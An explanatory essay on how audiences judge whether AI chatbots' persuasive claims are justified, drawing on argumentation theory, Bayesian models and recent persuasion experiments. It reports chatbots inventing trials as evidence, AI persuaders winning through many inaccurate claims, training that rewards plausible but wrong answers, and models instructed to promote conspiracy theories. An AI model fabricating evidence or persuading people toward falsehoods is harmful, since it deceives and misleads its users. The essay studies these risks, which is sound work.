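# How audiences judge the justification of persuasive claims made by AI systems

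## What it means for a persuasive claim to be justified

Persuasion is any change in a person's beliefs, attitudes or actions that a message causes. Psychologists have studied it experimentally since at least the 1950s. Much of their work concerns attitude change, which *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) defines as a shift in the direction or strength of someone's evaluation of an object, an idea or a policy. This definition doesn't require the shift to be sensible, and both careful and slick arguments can produce it.

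Philosophers of argument have mostly studied whether the reasons offered for a claim support it, not how audiences judge that support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* describes a split, dating back to ancient times, between logic, which treats an argument as an attempt to justify a conclusion, and rhetoric, which treats it as an attempt to win over an audience. AI chatbots now explain, advise and argue on a very large scale. Some of what they assert is well supported and some is not, and it is far from obvious that readers can tell which is which.

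Suppose someone who sleeps badly asks a chatbot for help, and it recommends a herbal supplement. (The supplement and all the evidence about it are invented.) The chatbot might cite a sound trial in which researchers randomly assigned 400 poor sleepers to take either the supplement or an identical dummy pill, and no one knew who was taking which until the end. After eight weeks, the supplement group was falling asleep 20 minutes sooner than the other group. Or the chatbot might cite one user, Dana, who took the supplement for two weeks and slept well. It could present either piece of evidence in a calm or an enthusiastic tone, which makes four possible messages.

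| | Calm | Enthusiastic |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | "In a trial of 400 poor sleepers, people who took it fell asleep 20 minutes sooner. It would probably help you." | "You're going to love this! In a trial of 400 poor sleepers, people who took it fell asleep 20 minutes sooner!" |
| Testimonial | "A user called Dana took it for two weeks and slept well. It would probably help you." | "You're going to love this! A user called Dana took it for two weeks and slept so well!" |

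### Truth, justification, convincingness and belief change

If a chatbot claims that a supplement works, the claim's truth depends on whether the supplement works, not on how the chatbot words it. Justification is how well the reasons and evidence given support the claim. Convincingness is how strong the reader finds the argument, and belief change is any resulting change in what the reader believes. These four usually occur together, so it is easy to measure one and report it as another.

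A true claim can have bad reasons behind it. If the supplement works and the chatbot mentions only Dana, a reader who buys it will sleep better without having had a good reason to expect that. A claim can also be false despite good reasons for it. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, about one in forty trials of a useless pill will show a benefit by chance. If the 400-person trial was one of these, the claim is false, but a reader who believed it did nothing wrong. Later trials could take that support away, so a claim is justified only relative to some body of evidence.

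A chatbot can cite a made-up trial as evidence for a claim. Its message can use exactly the same words as one citing a real trial, but the claim then lacks the support a real trial would give it. Readers can't detect this by reading the message carefully, so they have to look the trial up.

How convincing a reader finds a claim can differ from how justified it is. A reader may find Dana's case more impressive than an average over 400 strangers, or dismiss the trial because they dislike supplement companies, even though no company was involved. Convincingness also differs from belief change. A reader who already believes in the supplement can call the trial an excellent argument without changing any belief. Another might dismiss Dana's case but, a month later in a pharmacy, half remember that the supplement is supposed to work.

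Researchers have to choose between recording how persuasive people found a message and recording whether it changed their beliefs or behaviour. The first is easier to measure. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled experiments whose measures ranged from ratings of "perceived message effectiveness" to counts of people who complied. When a study reported more than one measure, the meta-analysis used the one closest to real change in belief or behaviour, because ratings of perceived effectiveness may overstate a message's influence.

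### Claims, data and warrants

The best-known account of how reasons support a claim comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). When a listener asks what a claim is based on, the speaker answers with facts, which Toulmin called data. The listener may accept the facts and still ask how the speaker gets from them to the claim. More facts would not help, because the listener could ask the same question about them. The speaker needs what Toulmin called a warrant, a general rule that permits the step from data of that kind to claims of that kind.

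In Toulmin's example, the claim is that Harry is a British subject, the datum is that Harry was born in Bermuda, and the warrant is that people born in Bermuda are British subjects. Speakers state their data and mostly leave their warrants unspoken. Toulmin compared the distinction between data and warrants to the one courts draw between questions of fact and questions of law. Some warrants justify adding "necessarily" to a claim, others only "probably" or "presumably" (Toulmin's qualifiers), and many have exceptions, which Toulmin called conditions of rebuttal.

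The supplement messages rely on quite different warrants. The warrant for the trial is roughly that if chance alone decided who took the pill, and the people who took it did clearly better, then the pill is probably the cause and will probably do the same for similar people. This is a decent rule, but it justifies only the "probably" in the message, and it has exceptions, such as a reader whose insomnia comes from a medication that nobody in the trial was taking. The warrant for Dana's story is that if one person slept well after taking something, it will help others sleep. Hardly anyone would accept that rule if it were stated outright. Bad sleep comes and goes, and people tend to try remedies when it is at its worst, so Dana was quite likely to improve anyway. Ten more stories picked from satisfied customers would add data without improving the warrant.

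Since warrants mostly go unstated, the audience has to fill them in. Informal logicians recommend following what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the principle of charity, which is to look for the interpretation that makes the argument as credible as possible. This is a good rule for analysing what another person meant, but it may be worse for reading the output of a system that can argue fluently for either side of a question, because a charitable reader could end up repairing an argument that never had a sound version.

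### Cogent arguments and effective ones

Toulmin's scheme separates the parts of an argument. To judge an argument's quality, argumentation researchers generally ask whether it is cogent. *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) draws on the literature to define a cogent argument as one whose premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient. A premise is acceptable if it is rationally worthy of belief, a standard theorists prefer to truth because the truth is often unclear. It is relevant if it counts for or against the conclusion. Premises are sufficient if together they give enough support to make drawing the conclusion rational. Dana's story is acceptable, since she probably did sleep well, and faintly relevant, but it is far from sufficient. A made-up trial would look relevant and sufficient but fail on acceptability.

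Effectiveness, the rhetorical counterpart, is an argument's success in persuading its target audience. Under this heading Wachsmuth and colleagues list the author's credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriate style and good arrangement. The chatbot's enthusiasm belongs here, and it changes nothing about the trial or about Dana. Appeals to feeling can still be legitimate, and the theorists Wachsmuth and colleagues survey don't reject them. An account of domestic abuse that left its readers unmoved would arguably be misleading. Chaïm Perelman, a founder of the modern study of rhetoric, had already asked whether a "strong" argument is one that persuades its audience or one that ought to.

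Even experts have trouble separating an argument's cogency from its effectiveness. Wachsmuth and colleagues took 320 short texts from online debate sites, on topics such as banning plastic water bottles, and three members of the team scored each one from 1 to 3 on cogency, effectiveness and 13 other qualities. Across the 304 texts that all three considered to be arguments, the scores for cogency and effectiveness correlated at .81. The scorers were judging how effective an argument would be, and nobody measured the texts' effect on an audience's beliefs. The correlation therefore doesn't establish that sound arguments tend to persuade, since someone who has just noticed that an argument is sound may assume that it works on other people. The scorers also agreed only moderately about either quality. Their scores for emotional appeal correlated weakly with effectiveness (.31), but most texts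 got the middle score for emotional appeal, and such limited variation can hide a relationship.

### Why AI makes the question pressing

Until recently, the evidence suggested that AI was about as persuasive as humans. Hölbling and colleagues searched for experiments up to May 2025 and found seven that met their criteria, with 17,422 participants and models ranging from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7. The average difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans was close to zero, although individual results varied widely.

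A study with newer models and stronger human opponents gave a clearer answer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute and several universities, reports four experiments covering 18,978 text conversations. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which, and rated it again. Fifty-six elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points further than a chat about a non-political subject did, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters. The AI's lead over professional canvassers was 5.9 points. The canvassers also tried raising money for Save the Children, a charity their firm had collected for over several years, from people who had just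 received a £1 bonus. They raised about 7 pence more per person than the control conversation did, and the AI raised 21 pence more.

When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

These results concern changes in belief and, in the case of the donations, action. The results on justification are more worrying. The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of its claims. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, but when the researchers limited it to the debaters' message length and typing speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups in the study, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.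 Participants hardly noticed inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong barely correlated (.05) with participants' feeling that their partner had lied or made things up.

This evidence has limits. The relationship between claims and persuasion is based on averages from 13 groups, and slowing the AI down changed the length, speed and content of its messages at once. The fact-checking covered the accuracy of individual statements, which is only the acceptability part of cogency. A conversation could contain 37 true statements that have little to do with whether the policy is a good idea.

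Those models had instructions to persuade. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, studied what models do without such instructions. They simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, starting from questions posted on Reddit about marketing, politics, mental health and things people wanted explained. One of the five models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labelled all the replies, including its own, for 40 persuasive techniques. Of 7,657 AI turns, 7,654 contained at least one technique, compared with 63% of the human comments on the same Reddit posts. The most common technique in AI turns was "logical appeal", which appeared in 69% of them and in 23% of human comments. In conversations about mental health, encouragement became much more frequent, appearing in 53% of turns.

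The audit counts giving a reason as a technique, so a good answer to an ordinary question would count toward the headline figure. That is very different from manipulation, which works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning. The users were also simulated, so nobody's beliefs were at stake. The audit does show that these models presented their answers as reasoning in more than two thirds of their turns, about three times as often as the Reddit commenters did. But a reply counts as a "logical appeal" if it has the form of an argument, even if its warrant is terrible.

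What audiences find convincing also matters because it can shape how chatbots are trained. Human ratings are slow, costly and inconsistent, so developers collect a limited number and use them to train a second model, a reward model, that predicts what people would prefer. They then adjust the chatbot step by step towards answers with a higher predicted rating. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes this procedure, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in some detail. Because the ratings record people's impressions of answers, training will reward justified claims if raters check the evidence. If they rate an answer with an enthusiastic Dana above one with a calm trial, training will produce more answers like the first, even if nobody at the company wanted that.

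Irving and Askell warned in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that a system that learns from human judgements might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people call best. It could come to give plausible but subtly wrong answers without any intent to deceive. They were interested in having two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which would only help if the judge could tell good arguments from bad. One of their questions for social scientists was therefore how the style of an argument affects judgement. People might judge well when arguments consist of calm, factual statements and badly when arguments are designed to stir strong emotions, but Irving and Askell added that the reverse could, counterintuitively, be true. A calm tone distracts the reader less, but it can also make the flaws in a bad argument harder to notice, whereas gushing might put people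 on their guard. It is unclear, for example, whether a poor sleeper would be better at telling a clinical trial from a testimonial if a chatbot described both calmly or both enthusiastically.

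## How to measure whether an audience responds to justification

To test whether an effusive chatbot impairs a poor sleeper's judgement, an experimenter needs a standard for how much each message should persuade a reader, and a way to score readers against it. Many persuasion experiments lack such a standard, so they measure which message people believed or admired more but not whether that response was justified.

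### How far a message should move a reader

The most fully worked-out standard comes from two psychologists, Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*. They represent a belief as a probability between 0 and 1, and use Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability, to work out how much a piece of evidence should change it. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A reader who gives the supplement a 0.30 chance of working has odds of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. Once the reader has seen some evidence, the theorem gives:

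posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the reader's odds that the claim is true before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after seeing it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting this evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. When the ratio is 1, the evidence is equally likely either way, so the reader's odds shouldn't change.

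About one trial in forty would show a benefit from a useless supplement by chance. Suppose four in five would show a benefit if the supplement worked. A positive trial then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.025, or 32, and should raise belief that the supplement works from 0.30 to 0.93. A chatbot looking for a satisfied user like Dana would find one almost as easily if the supplement did nothing. If her story has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, it should raise belief from 0.30 to only 0.34.

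This way of counting separates how convinced a reader ends up from how much the argument contributed, which Hahn and Oaksford call its force. Someone who was already sure about the supplement will still be sure after hearing about Dana, but the story will have added little to their confidence. The distinction also explains what is wrong with "God exists, because God exists". The argument is logically valid, since the conclusion follows from the premise, but it has no force because nobody could believe the conclusion more strongly after hearing it.

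Hahn and Oaksford developed the account to explain fallacies, which are recognised patterns of argument whose premises don't support their conclusions. An example is "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't." "This drug is safe, because fifty studies have found no side effects" has much the same form, but it is a decent argument because the studies would probably have found side effects if there were any. Nobody has a test that would reliably detect ghosts. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, therefore treat the strength of these arguments as depending on their content. An experimenter can't label a message unjustified merely because it fits the pattern of a recognised fallacy.

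### When the source may be unreliable

A chatbot may have made up the trial it reports. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, showed how to build this doubt into the likelihood ratio. The probability of receiving the report if the claim is true is a weighted average:

P(report if true) = P(reliable) × P(report if true and reliable) + P(unreliable) × P(report if true and unreliable)

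The same sum for a false claim gives the bottom half of the ratio.

To use the formula, a reader needs some idea of what an unreliable source does. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple model in which an unreliable source's claims are unrelated to the truth, like coin flips. Suppose a reliable chatbot would recommend the supplement with probability 0.8 if it worked and 0.2 if it didn't, and an unreliable one would recommend it with probability 0.5 either way. The reader starts at 0.30.

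| | 0.9 chance that the source is reliable | 0.2 chance that the source is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the message if the claim is true | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77 | 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.56 |
| Probability of the message if the claim is false | 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.23 | 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.44 |
| Likelihood ratio | 3.35 | 1.27 |
| Posterior odds | 1.43 | 0.55 |
| Belief afterwards | 0.59 | 0.35 |

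A completely reliable chatbot would have brought the reader's probability to 0.63, so a little distrust has little effect, while heavy distrust brings the ratio close to 1. Better evidence does little to offset heavy distrust. Suppose the reliable chatbot recommended the supplement if and only if it worked. A reader who saw only a 0.2 chance that the chatbot was reliable should still only reach 0.39. By the same reasoning, someone who suspects a chatbot of inventing its trials has no reason to be much more impressed by a trial of 40,000 people than by a trial of 400.

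The message is also evidence about the source. The reader in the table thought the claim unlikely to begin with, so hearing it should lower their estimate of the chance that the chatbot is reliable, from 0.90 to 0.87 in the left-hand column. Collins and colleagues found that people trusted a source less after it made a surprising claim, such as that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, and gave more weight to claims from sources they trusted. Collins and colleagues also discuss a model in which some sources are less accurate than chance. If a used-car dealer always recommends the worse car, the recommendation has a ratio below 1 and should lower the buyer's opinion of that car.

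Some argumentation theorists, including Douglas Walton and Robert Ennis, doubt that people can put numbers on their beliefs as exactly as this approach seems to require. Hahn and Oaksford reply that the numbers can be as coarse as the problem allows, and that a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "almost certain" will often do. Another worry is that starting beliefs, or priors, are personal, so any conclusion could be reasonable for somebody. Hahn and Oaksford accept part of this objection, and think the dependence on priors is a virtue where evidence is scarce. But readers with different priors should still agree about which of two reasons is stronger, unless they disagree about the reasons themselves. With enough evidence their beliefs should also converge, except when a reader's prior is exactly 0 or 1, which no evidence can change.

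Because readers can disagree about the reasons themselves, anyone testing whether audiences respond to justification has to take the likelihoods from what is known about trials and testimonials. A reader might sincerely think that one good night's sleep is four times as likely if a supplement works as if it doesn't. Dana's story would then raise that reader's probability that the supplement works from 0.30 to 0.63, exactly as Bayes' theorem requires. Asking readers for the likelihoods would test only whether their opinions are consistent with one another.

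### Discernment and readiness to accept

Experimenters rarely know every reader's prior. The usual design is simpler. They show people some justified claims and some unjustified ones, and ask which ones they accept. The results are two proportions, the acceptance rate for justified claims (H, for "hits") and the acceptance rate for unjustified claims (F, for "false alarms"). Signal detection theory, which psychologists borrowed from radar engineering in the 1950s, turns these into two other numbers:

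d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It converts 0.50 to 0, 0.84 to about 1, and 0.16 to about −1.

The formulas assume that each message leaves an impression of strength, which varies from reader to reader and from message to message. The impressions left by justified claims form one bell curve, and those left by unjustified claims form another with the same spread. Readers accept a claim when its impression falls above some cut-off. The distance between the middles of the two curves, d', measures discernment, which is how much more readily an audience accepts justified claims than unjustified ones. The position of the cut-off, c, measures the audience's general readiness to accept claims. A negative c means that the audience leans towards accepting them.

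Suppose an experimenter tests the four supplement messages, counting the claim as justified when the trial supports it and unjustified when only Dana does. The table gives invented results for the calm messages and two possible results for the enthusiastic ones.

| | Accept with trial (H) | Accept with testimonial (F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Enthusiastic, if readers become more agreeable | 0.90 | 0.46 | 1.38 | −0.59 |
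| Enthusiastic, if readers become less discerning | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.94 | −0.37 |

In both enthusiastic results, acceptance of the testimonial rises from 30% to 46%, so enthusiasm makes the unjustified claim more compelling. The agreeable readers accept more of everything and can still distinguish a trial from a testimonial as well as before. The less discerning readers have lost some of that ability, because enthusiasm increased their acceptance of only the testimonial. Researchers who tested only testimonials could not distinguish these two results, however many people took part. Studies of emotional language have the same ambiguity, as do studies that tell readers ChatGPT edited a message.

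A general warning to be sceptical might bring the agreeable readers back to where they started. The same warning would make the less discerning readers less likely to accept the testimonial, but it would also make them reject good evidence. They need help seeing what is wrong with Dana's story.

A high readiness to accept isn't always a mistake either. Someone may reasonably say yes to both messages if they already have good grounds for thinking the supplement works, or if they don't mind risking a few pounds for a chance of sleeping. Being swayed by a change of tone is harder to justify. If a chatbot is equally enthusiastic about supplements that work and supplements that don't, its enthusiasm has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't affect whether someone believes the claim. Its tone would carry information if it were enthusiastic only about well-tested products.

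Among the agreeable readers, H minus F shrinks from 50 percentage points to 44 although d' does not fall, so a researcher who used only the difference might report a loss of discernment. The choice between the two measures depends on whether the bell curves describe the readers well, which can't be determined from two proportions alone. With 100 judgements of each message, a fall in d' from 1.37 to 0.94 would be only about one and a half times its standard error, so a fairly serious loss of discernment could easily be mistaken for noise.

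### When "strong" just means "persuasive"

To measure an audience's discernment, someone must first sort the claims into justified and unjustified without relying on the audience's own reactions. Much of the psychology of persuasion uses those reactions to judge the quality of arguments. According to Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's Elaboration Likelihood Model, people who are willing and able to think about a message respond to the quality of its arguments, while others rely on cues such as the speaker's authority. To find arguments of different quality, Petty and Cacioppo asked people to think about candidate messages. They classed a message as strong if it prompted mostly favourable thoughts and weak if it prompted mostly unfavourable ones.

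The communication researchers Daniel O'Keefe and Sally Jackson objected that this is circular. If strong arguments are defined as the ones people respond to favorably when they think about them, experiments can hardly discover that people who think about strong arguments find them persuasive. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo’s ‘Strong’ And ‘Weak’* (2002) quotes O'Keefe comparing this to discovering that bachelors are unmarried. O'Keefe added that if the strong arguments had failed, the researchers would have concluded that they had picked the wrong arguments or that their readers weren't thinking hard enough, so no result could have counted against the theory.

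Petty and Cacioppo have a reasonable defence because they wanted to know when people think about a message at all. Arguments that thoughtful people like or dislike are a good tool for that purpose. Hahn and colleagues note that persuasion researchers have used messages and sources almost exclusively in this way, to isolate the two routes to persuasion. The problem is citing the same experiments as proof that careful readers follow good reasons.

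The strong arguments could still have been good ones. O'Keefe, in *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*, thought they were, and suggested checking them against an independent account of argument quality. The 2002 paper did this for Petty and Cacioppo's 18 best-known arguments, which all recommend a final examination for university students. Two judges, one of them a lecturer in argumentation, tested each argument with a set of critical questions, such as whether something else could explain the result. The strong arguments passed 90% of the questions and failed 3%, while the weak ones passed 71% and failed 25%, so the labels weren't arbitrary.

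But the effects promised in the strong arguments were also more desirable. They included higher starting salaries, while those in the weak arguments included more anxiety. In an earlier study by Charles Areni and Richard Lutz, readers noticed this difference in desirability but didn't notice any difference in how likely the effects were. A chatbot could exploit the same habit by promising two extra hours of sleep instead of 20 minutes, without any better evidence.

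The 2002 paper also reports an experiment that kept the promised benefits the same and varied the support for them. Sixty students at the University of Nijmegen read that an oral examination would bring better grades, better teaching and higher salaries. In the weak version, the support for each benefit was flawed. The university whose grades had risen had also replaced all its lectures with tutorials, the text cited a single teacher instead of the education ministry, and the evidence on salaries came from one hotel and catering school. The flaws made no detectable difference to the students' attitudes, even among those who believed they would have to take the examination. Of the 302 positive or negative thoughts the students wrote down, two mentioned a flaw.

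With 30 readers for each version, the experiment could have detected only a large effect on attitudes. The count of thoughts readers wrote down is stronger evidence, and it suggests that they miss this kind of weakness altogether, although people may notice a flaw without writing it down. If readers do miss it, the poor sleeper might also overlook Dana's likely recovery without any pill, which is the same sort of problem as the tutorials.

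### What people do when the standard comes first

People judge strength better when experimenters define it in advance and make it easy to see. Hahn and colleagues showed 97 sixth-form students in Wales short dialogues in which one character argued, for example, that a drug was safe because either one experiment or fifty had found no side effects. The character had read this either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from an address at "wowee.com". The students rated how convinced the other character should be. They gave higher ratings for fifty experiments than for one and for *Science* than for the email, and the ratings were particularly high when the better evidence came from the better source. This roughly matches the formula for unreliable sources, in which good evidence adds little if nobody can trust the source.

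Those ratings concern what should convince someone else. In their other experiment, Hahn and colleagues measured 120 undergraduates' own beliefs before and after a message about an invented energy drink. The message offered test results, testimonials from sports teams and athletes, or effusive copy claiming that the drink's bubbles made the writers feel they could climb Everest. Its source was either a consumer watchdog or the same kind of email. Test results changed beliefs more than testimonials did when the source was the email, but there was no detectable difference between the two when it was the watchdog.

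This needn't be an error, because a reader could reasonably trust a watchdog not to pass on worthless testimonials. Hahn and colleagues regard it as consistent with their account, since belief has less room to rise when a message is already fairly convincing. But the account also allows the opposite pattern when messages are less convincing, so the experiment could hardly have contradicted it. The experiment also reveals little about the effect of enthusiasm, because the most effusive message was also the one without evidence, and there was no calm version of it for comparison.

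Numerical predictions are a harder test. *Rational argument, rational inference* describes an experiment by Adam Harris, Anne Hsu and Jens Koed Madsen on arguments of the form "that policy is a bad idea, because Hitler had it too". Participants rated how convincing the argument was on five topics, then estimated what share of good and bad policies in each area Hitler had been responsible for. Bayes' theorem, applied to those estimates, accounted for 92% of the variation between the topics' average ratings. This close fit shows that people's judgements agreed with their own estimates, but those estimates might have been badly wrong.

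An earlier experiment by Harris and Hahn, described in the same review, fixed the probabilities instead of having participants supply them. In the scenario, police were searching a city for a body, and a map divided into 100 squares showed where each of two or three fallible witnesses thought it might be. Participants judged how likely the body was to be in a particular area when the witnesses only partly agreed. The correct answers, calculated from the map and the witnesses' reliability, accounted for 91% of the variation in participants' judgements.

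People therefore seem able to weigh evidence sensibly when its strength is easy to see, as with fifty studies against one or overlapping areas on a map. The Nijmegen students had to think for themselves that the tutorials might have raised the grades, because the message didn't point this out, and reading a chatbot's argument is usually more like their task.

Researchers can also take their standard from the rules of fair argument. An honest advocate should state their conclusion plainly. *Persuasive success and normatively desirable argumentative conduct* (2002) reviews experiments in which advocates who did this persuaded people more than advocates who left the conclusion unstated. Good conduct and persuasive success went together in this respect, although an advocate can state a conclusion clearly and still support it with very poor evidence.

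### Ratings and soundness

In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), Robinson, Williams and colleagues set out to compare how persuasive debaters seem with how well they argue. They built a debating platform, PERSUASIO, and collected 192 debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. The 22 debaters were 13 computer science undergraduates and nine AI systems, made by running GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium in three set-ups each. Crowdworkers compared four-turn excerpts from different debates and chose the more persuasive speaker, making 9,702 judgements. All nine AI systems ranked above all 13 undergraduates for persuasiveness.

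In the researchers' other ranking, which they call logical persuasiveness, first place went to a student whom the crowdworkers had ranked fifteenth, and students took five of the top ten places. The GPT-4o set-up that the crowdworkers had liked best fell to thirteenth. Robinson and colleagues conclude that there is a systematic gap between rhetorical fluency and argumentative strength.

That conclusion depends on what the logical ranking measures. A debater on PERSUASIO won when the opponent conceded the point or withdrew their opening claim. If neither debater did so, the debate was a draw. AI models sorted each sentence into types such as "claim", "why" and "concede", but no independent judge examined the arguments, so each AI debater's own moves in effect determined whether it lost. A debater who never conceded or withdrew their claim couldn't lose, however bad their arguments. The students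 may have done well because they argued soundly, or because they conceded less readily than models trained to be agreeable. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that models may differ in how readily they concede.

The gap is also smaller than it sounds. All nine AI systems finished in the top 14 of the logical ranking, and their average place was 8, compared with 14 for the students. The two rankings put 38% of all pairs of debaters in opposite orders, while unrelated rankings would do so for about half. The study included no significance tests. It does show that seeming persuasive to onlookers is different from getting an opponent to give in, but neither is the same as having good reasons.

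Expert evaluators may be an unreliable alternative because they can disagree about which argument is more persuasive. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, asked two law graduates to compare 180 pairs of legal arguments written by four AI models. Both arguments in a pair supported the same side of the same case, and the graduates chose the one they thought more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs, compared with about 90 expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.116.

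The graduates' disagreement doesn't mean that lawyers can't recognise a good argument. Appeal judges had themselves disagreed on these cases, and two competent arguments for the same side may differ very little. The graduates were also predicting what would persuade a judge, which is a question about convincingness. Even so, a researcher who had hired only one of them would have had a clear ranking of the four models and no sign that the other graduate would rank them differently.

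Using AI models as judges doesn't solve the problem. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) tested 12 models on nearly 14,000 pairs of arguments that crowdworkers had already compared. The best model reached moderate agreement with the workers (kappa = 0.493). But only one worker had judged each pair, so even a perfect score would show only that a model could reproduce those workers' impressions. In the legal study, models acting as judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive of the four advocates, but neither law graduate ranked it last.

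Experimenters can avoid relying on anyone's impressions by choosing questions with known answers. They can then mark each claim true or false and count how often people reach the correct answer, although a true claim may still be poorly justified.

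## Whether true claims have an advantage when AI argues for them

Researchers can use questions with known answers to test whether AI persuasion has a truth advantage, meaning that equally skilled persuasion works better for true claims than for false ones. If it does, people who hear from many chatbots with different aims might end up better informed on balance, even if some of the chatbots mislead them. Otherwise, people's beliefs will depend more on what the chatbots' operators want them to believe.

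### Why the truth might win

The argument for a truth advantage goes roughly like this:

1. People find good reasons more persuasive than bad ones.
2. There are better reasons for true claims than for false ones.
3. So a persuader who relies on reasons will do better when arguing for the truth.

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people respond to good reasons. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he writes that people have mental mechanisms of "open vigilance" for working out whom and what to believe, and that virtually all attempts at mass persuasion by religious leaders, politicians and advertisers fail. The psychologist Leda Cosmides summarises the evolutionary part of his argument in *Why people are not as gullible as we think*, saying that language could not have evolved if dishonest speakers could easily exploit their listeners. In a passage that appears in strategy+business'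 *The evolution of trust*, Mercier adds that people who get to discuss an issue become much better at telling which opinions to accept. The reviewer in Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* agrees that people are vigilant but doubts that this makes deception rare or unsuccessful.

The psychologist Tom Stafford applied similar reasoning to AI in *Language models are persuasive* (December 2025). Two large studies of political persuasion had just found that AI models persuade mainly by offering facts and evidence, and that personalising the message adds little. Stafford takes this as good news for human rationality, because if models have to persuade with facts, the advantage should eventually go to whoever's case best fits the truth.

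The weak point is an unstated assumption that audiences can tell real evidence from invented evidence. If the sleep supplement works, an honest chatbot can probably cite a good trial, and if it doesn't, the chatbot may have only Dana's testimonial. A dishonest chatbot can cite an invented trial of 400 poor sleepers either way. Even a reader who is excellent at telling trials from testimonials gains nothing from that skill, because the false claim now comes with a trial too. Human liars can also invent trials, but few can make up a detailed and plausible study in two seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate claims predict persuasion less well than claims in general, which is an early sign that the assumption may be false.

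Stafford anticipates this objection and replies that people have been able to fill books with lies for thousands of years, yet human reason has persisted. If models start presenting made-up facts, Stafford argues, people will learn to trust them less, and the models will lose their power to persuade. This reply requires readers to find out eventually that the chatbot invents trials, even if they don't spot an invented trial when they see one.

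### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) report the largest direct comparison in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, which covers four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as that the government sprays chemicals from planes to control behaviour, and rated how confident they were that it was true, from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose ratings were between 25 and 75. They randomly assigned each person to chat with an AI that argued for or against the theory, then asked for a new rating. Participants typically sent four or five messages. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

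Recruiting only people who are unsure about a theory allows a fair comparison between arguments for it and arguments against it. Committed believers and sceptics differ in many ways, so testing arguments against the theory on believers and arguments for it on sceptics would mean comparing different kinds of people.

| Experiment | AI model | Rise in belief when the AI argued for the theory | Fall in belief when the AI argued against it |
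|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1,092 people) | GPT-4o without its usual safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| 2 (814 people) | Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| 3 (818 people) | GPT-4o, told to argue accurately | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| 4 (1,272 people, including a fourth model) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| 4 | Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

In the first two experiments, the AI was about as good at promoting the theories as at debunking them. The confidence intervals are consistent with a truth advantage of at most about 1 point in the first experiment and 3.6 points in the second. In the fourth experiment, debunking worked better for Gemini, and promoting worked slightly better for Claude and Grok.

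In the first experiment, large changes of mind were more common when the AI argued for the truth, though the averages don't show this difference. Among people who heard the case against their theory, 16% moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that true claims may be better at producing large changes of mind, but the rating scale could explain some of the gap. Participants started at 55 on average, and anyone who started above 60 could not rise by 40 points, while only people who started below 40 could not fall that far.

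The false beliefs were also easy to reverse. After the promoting conversations, participants read that the AI had probably given them false information, and a second AI rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. With standard GPT-4o, belief ended 3.2 points below where it had started. This suggests that a single conversation doesn't entrench a belief deeply. But most people don't get as much help as these participants, who were corrected within minutes and told first that the AI had been misleading.

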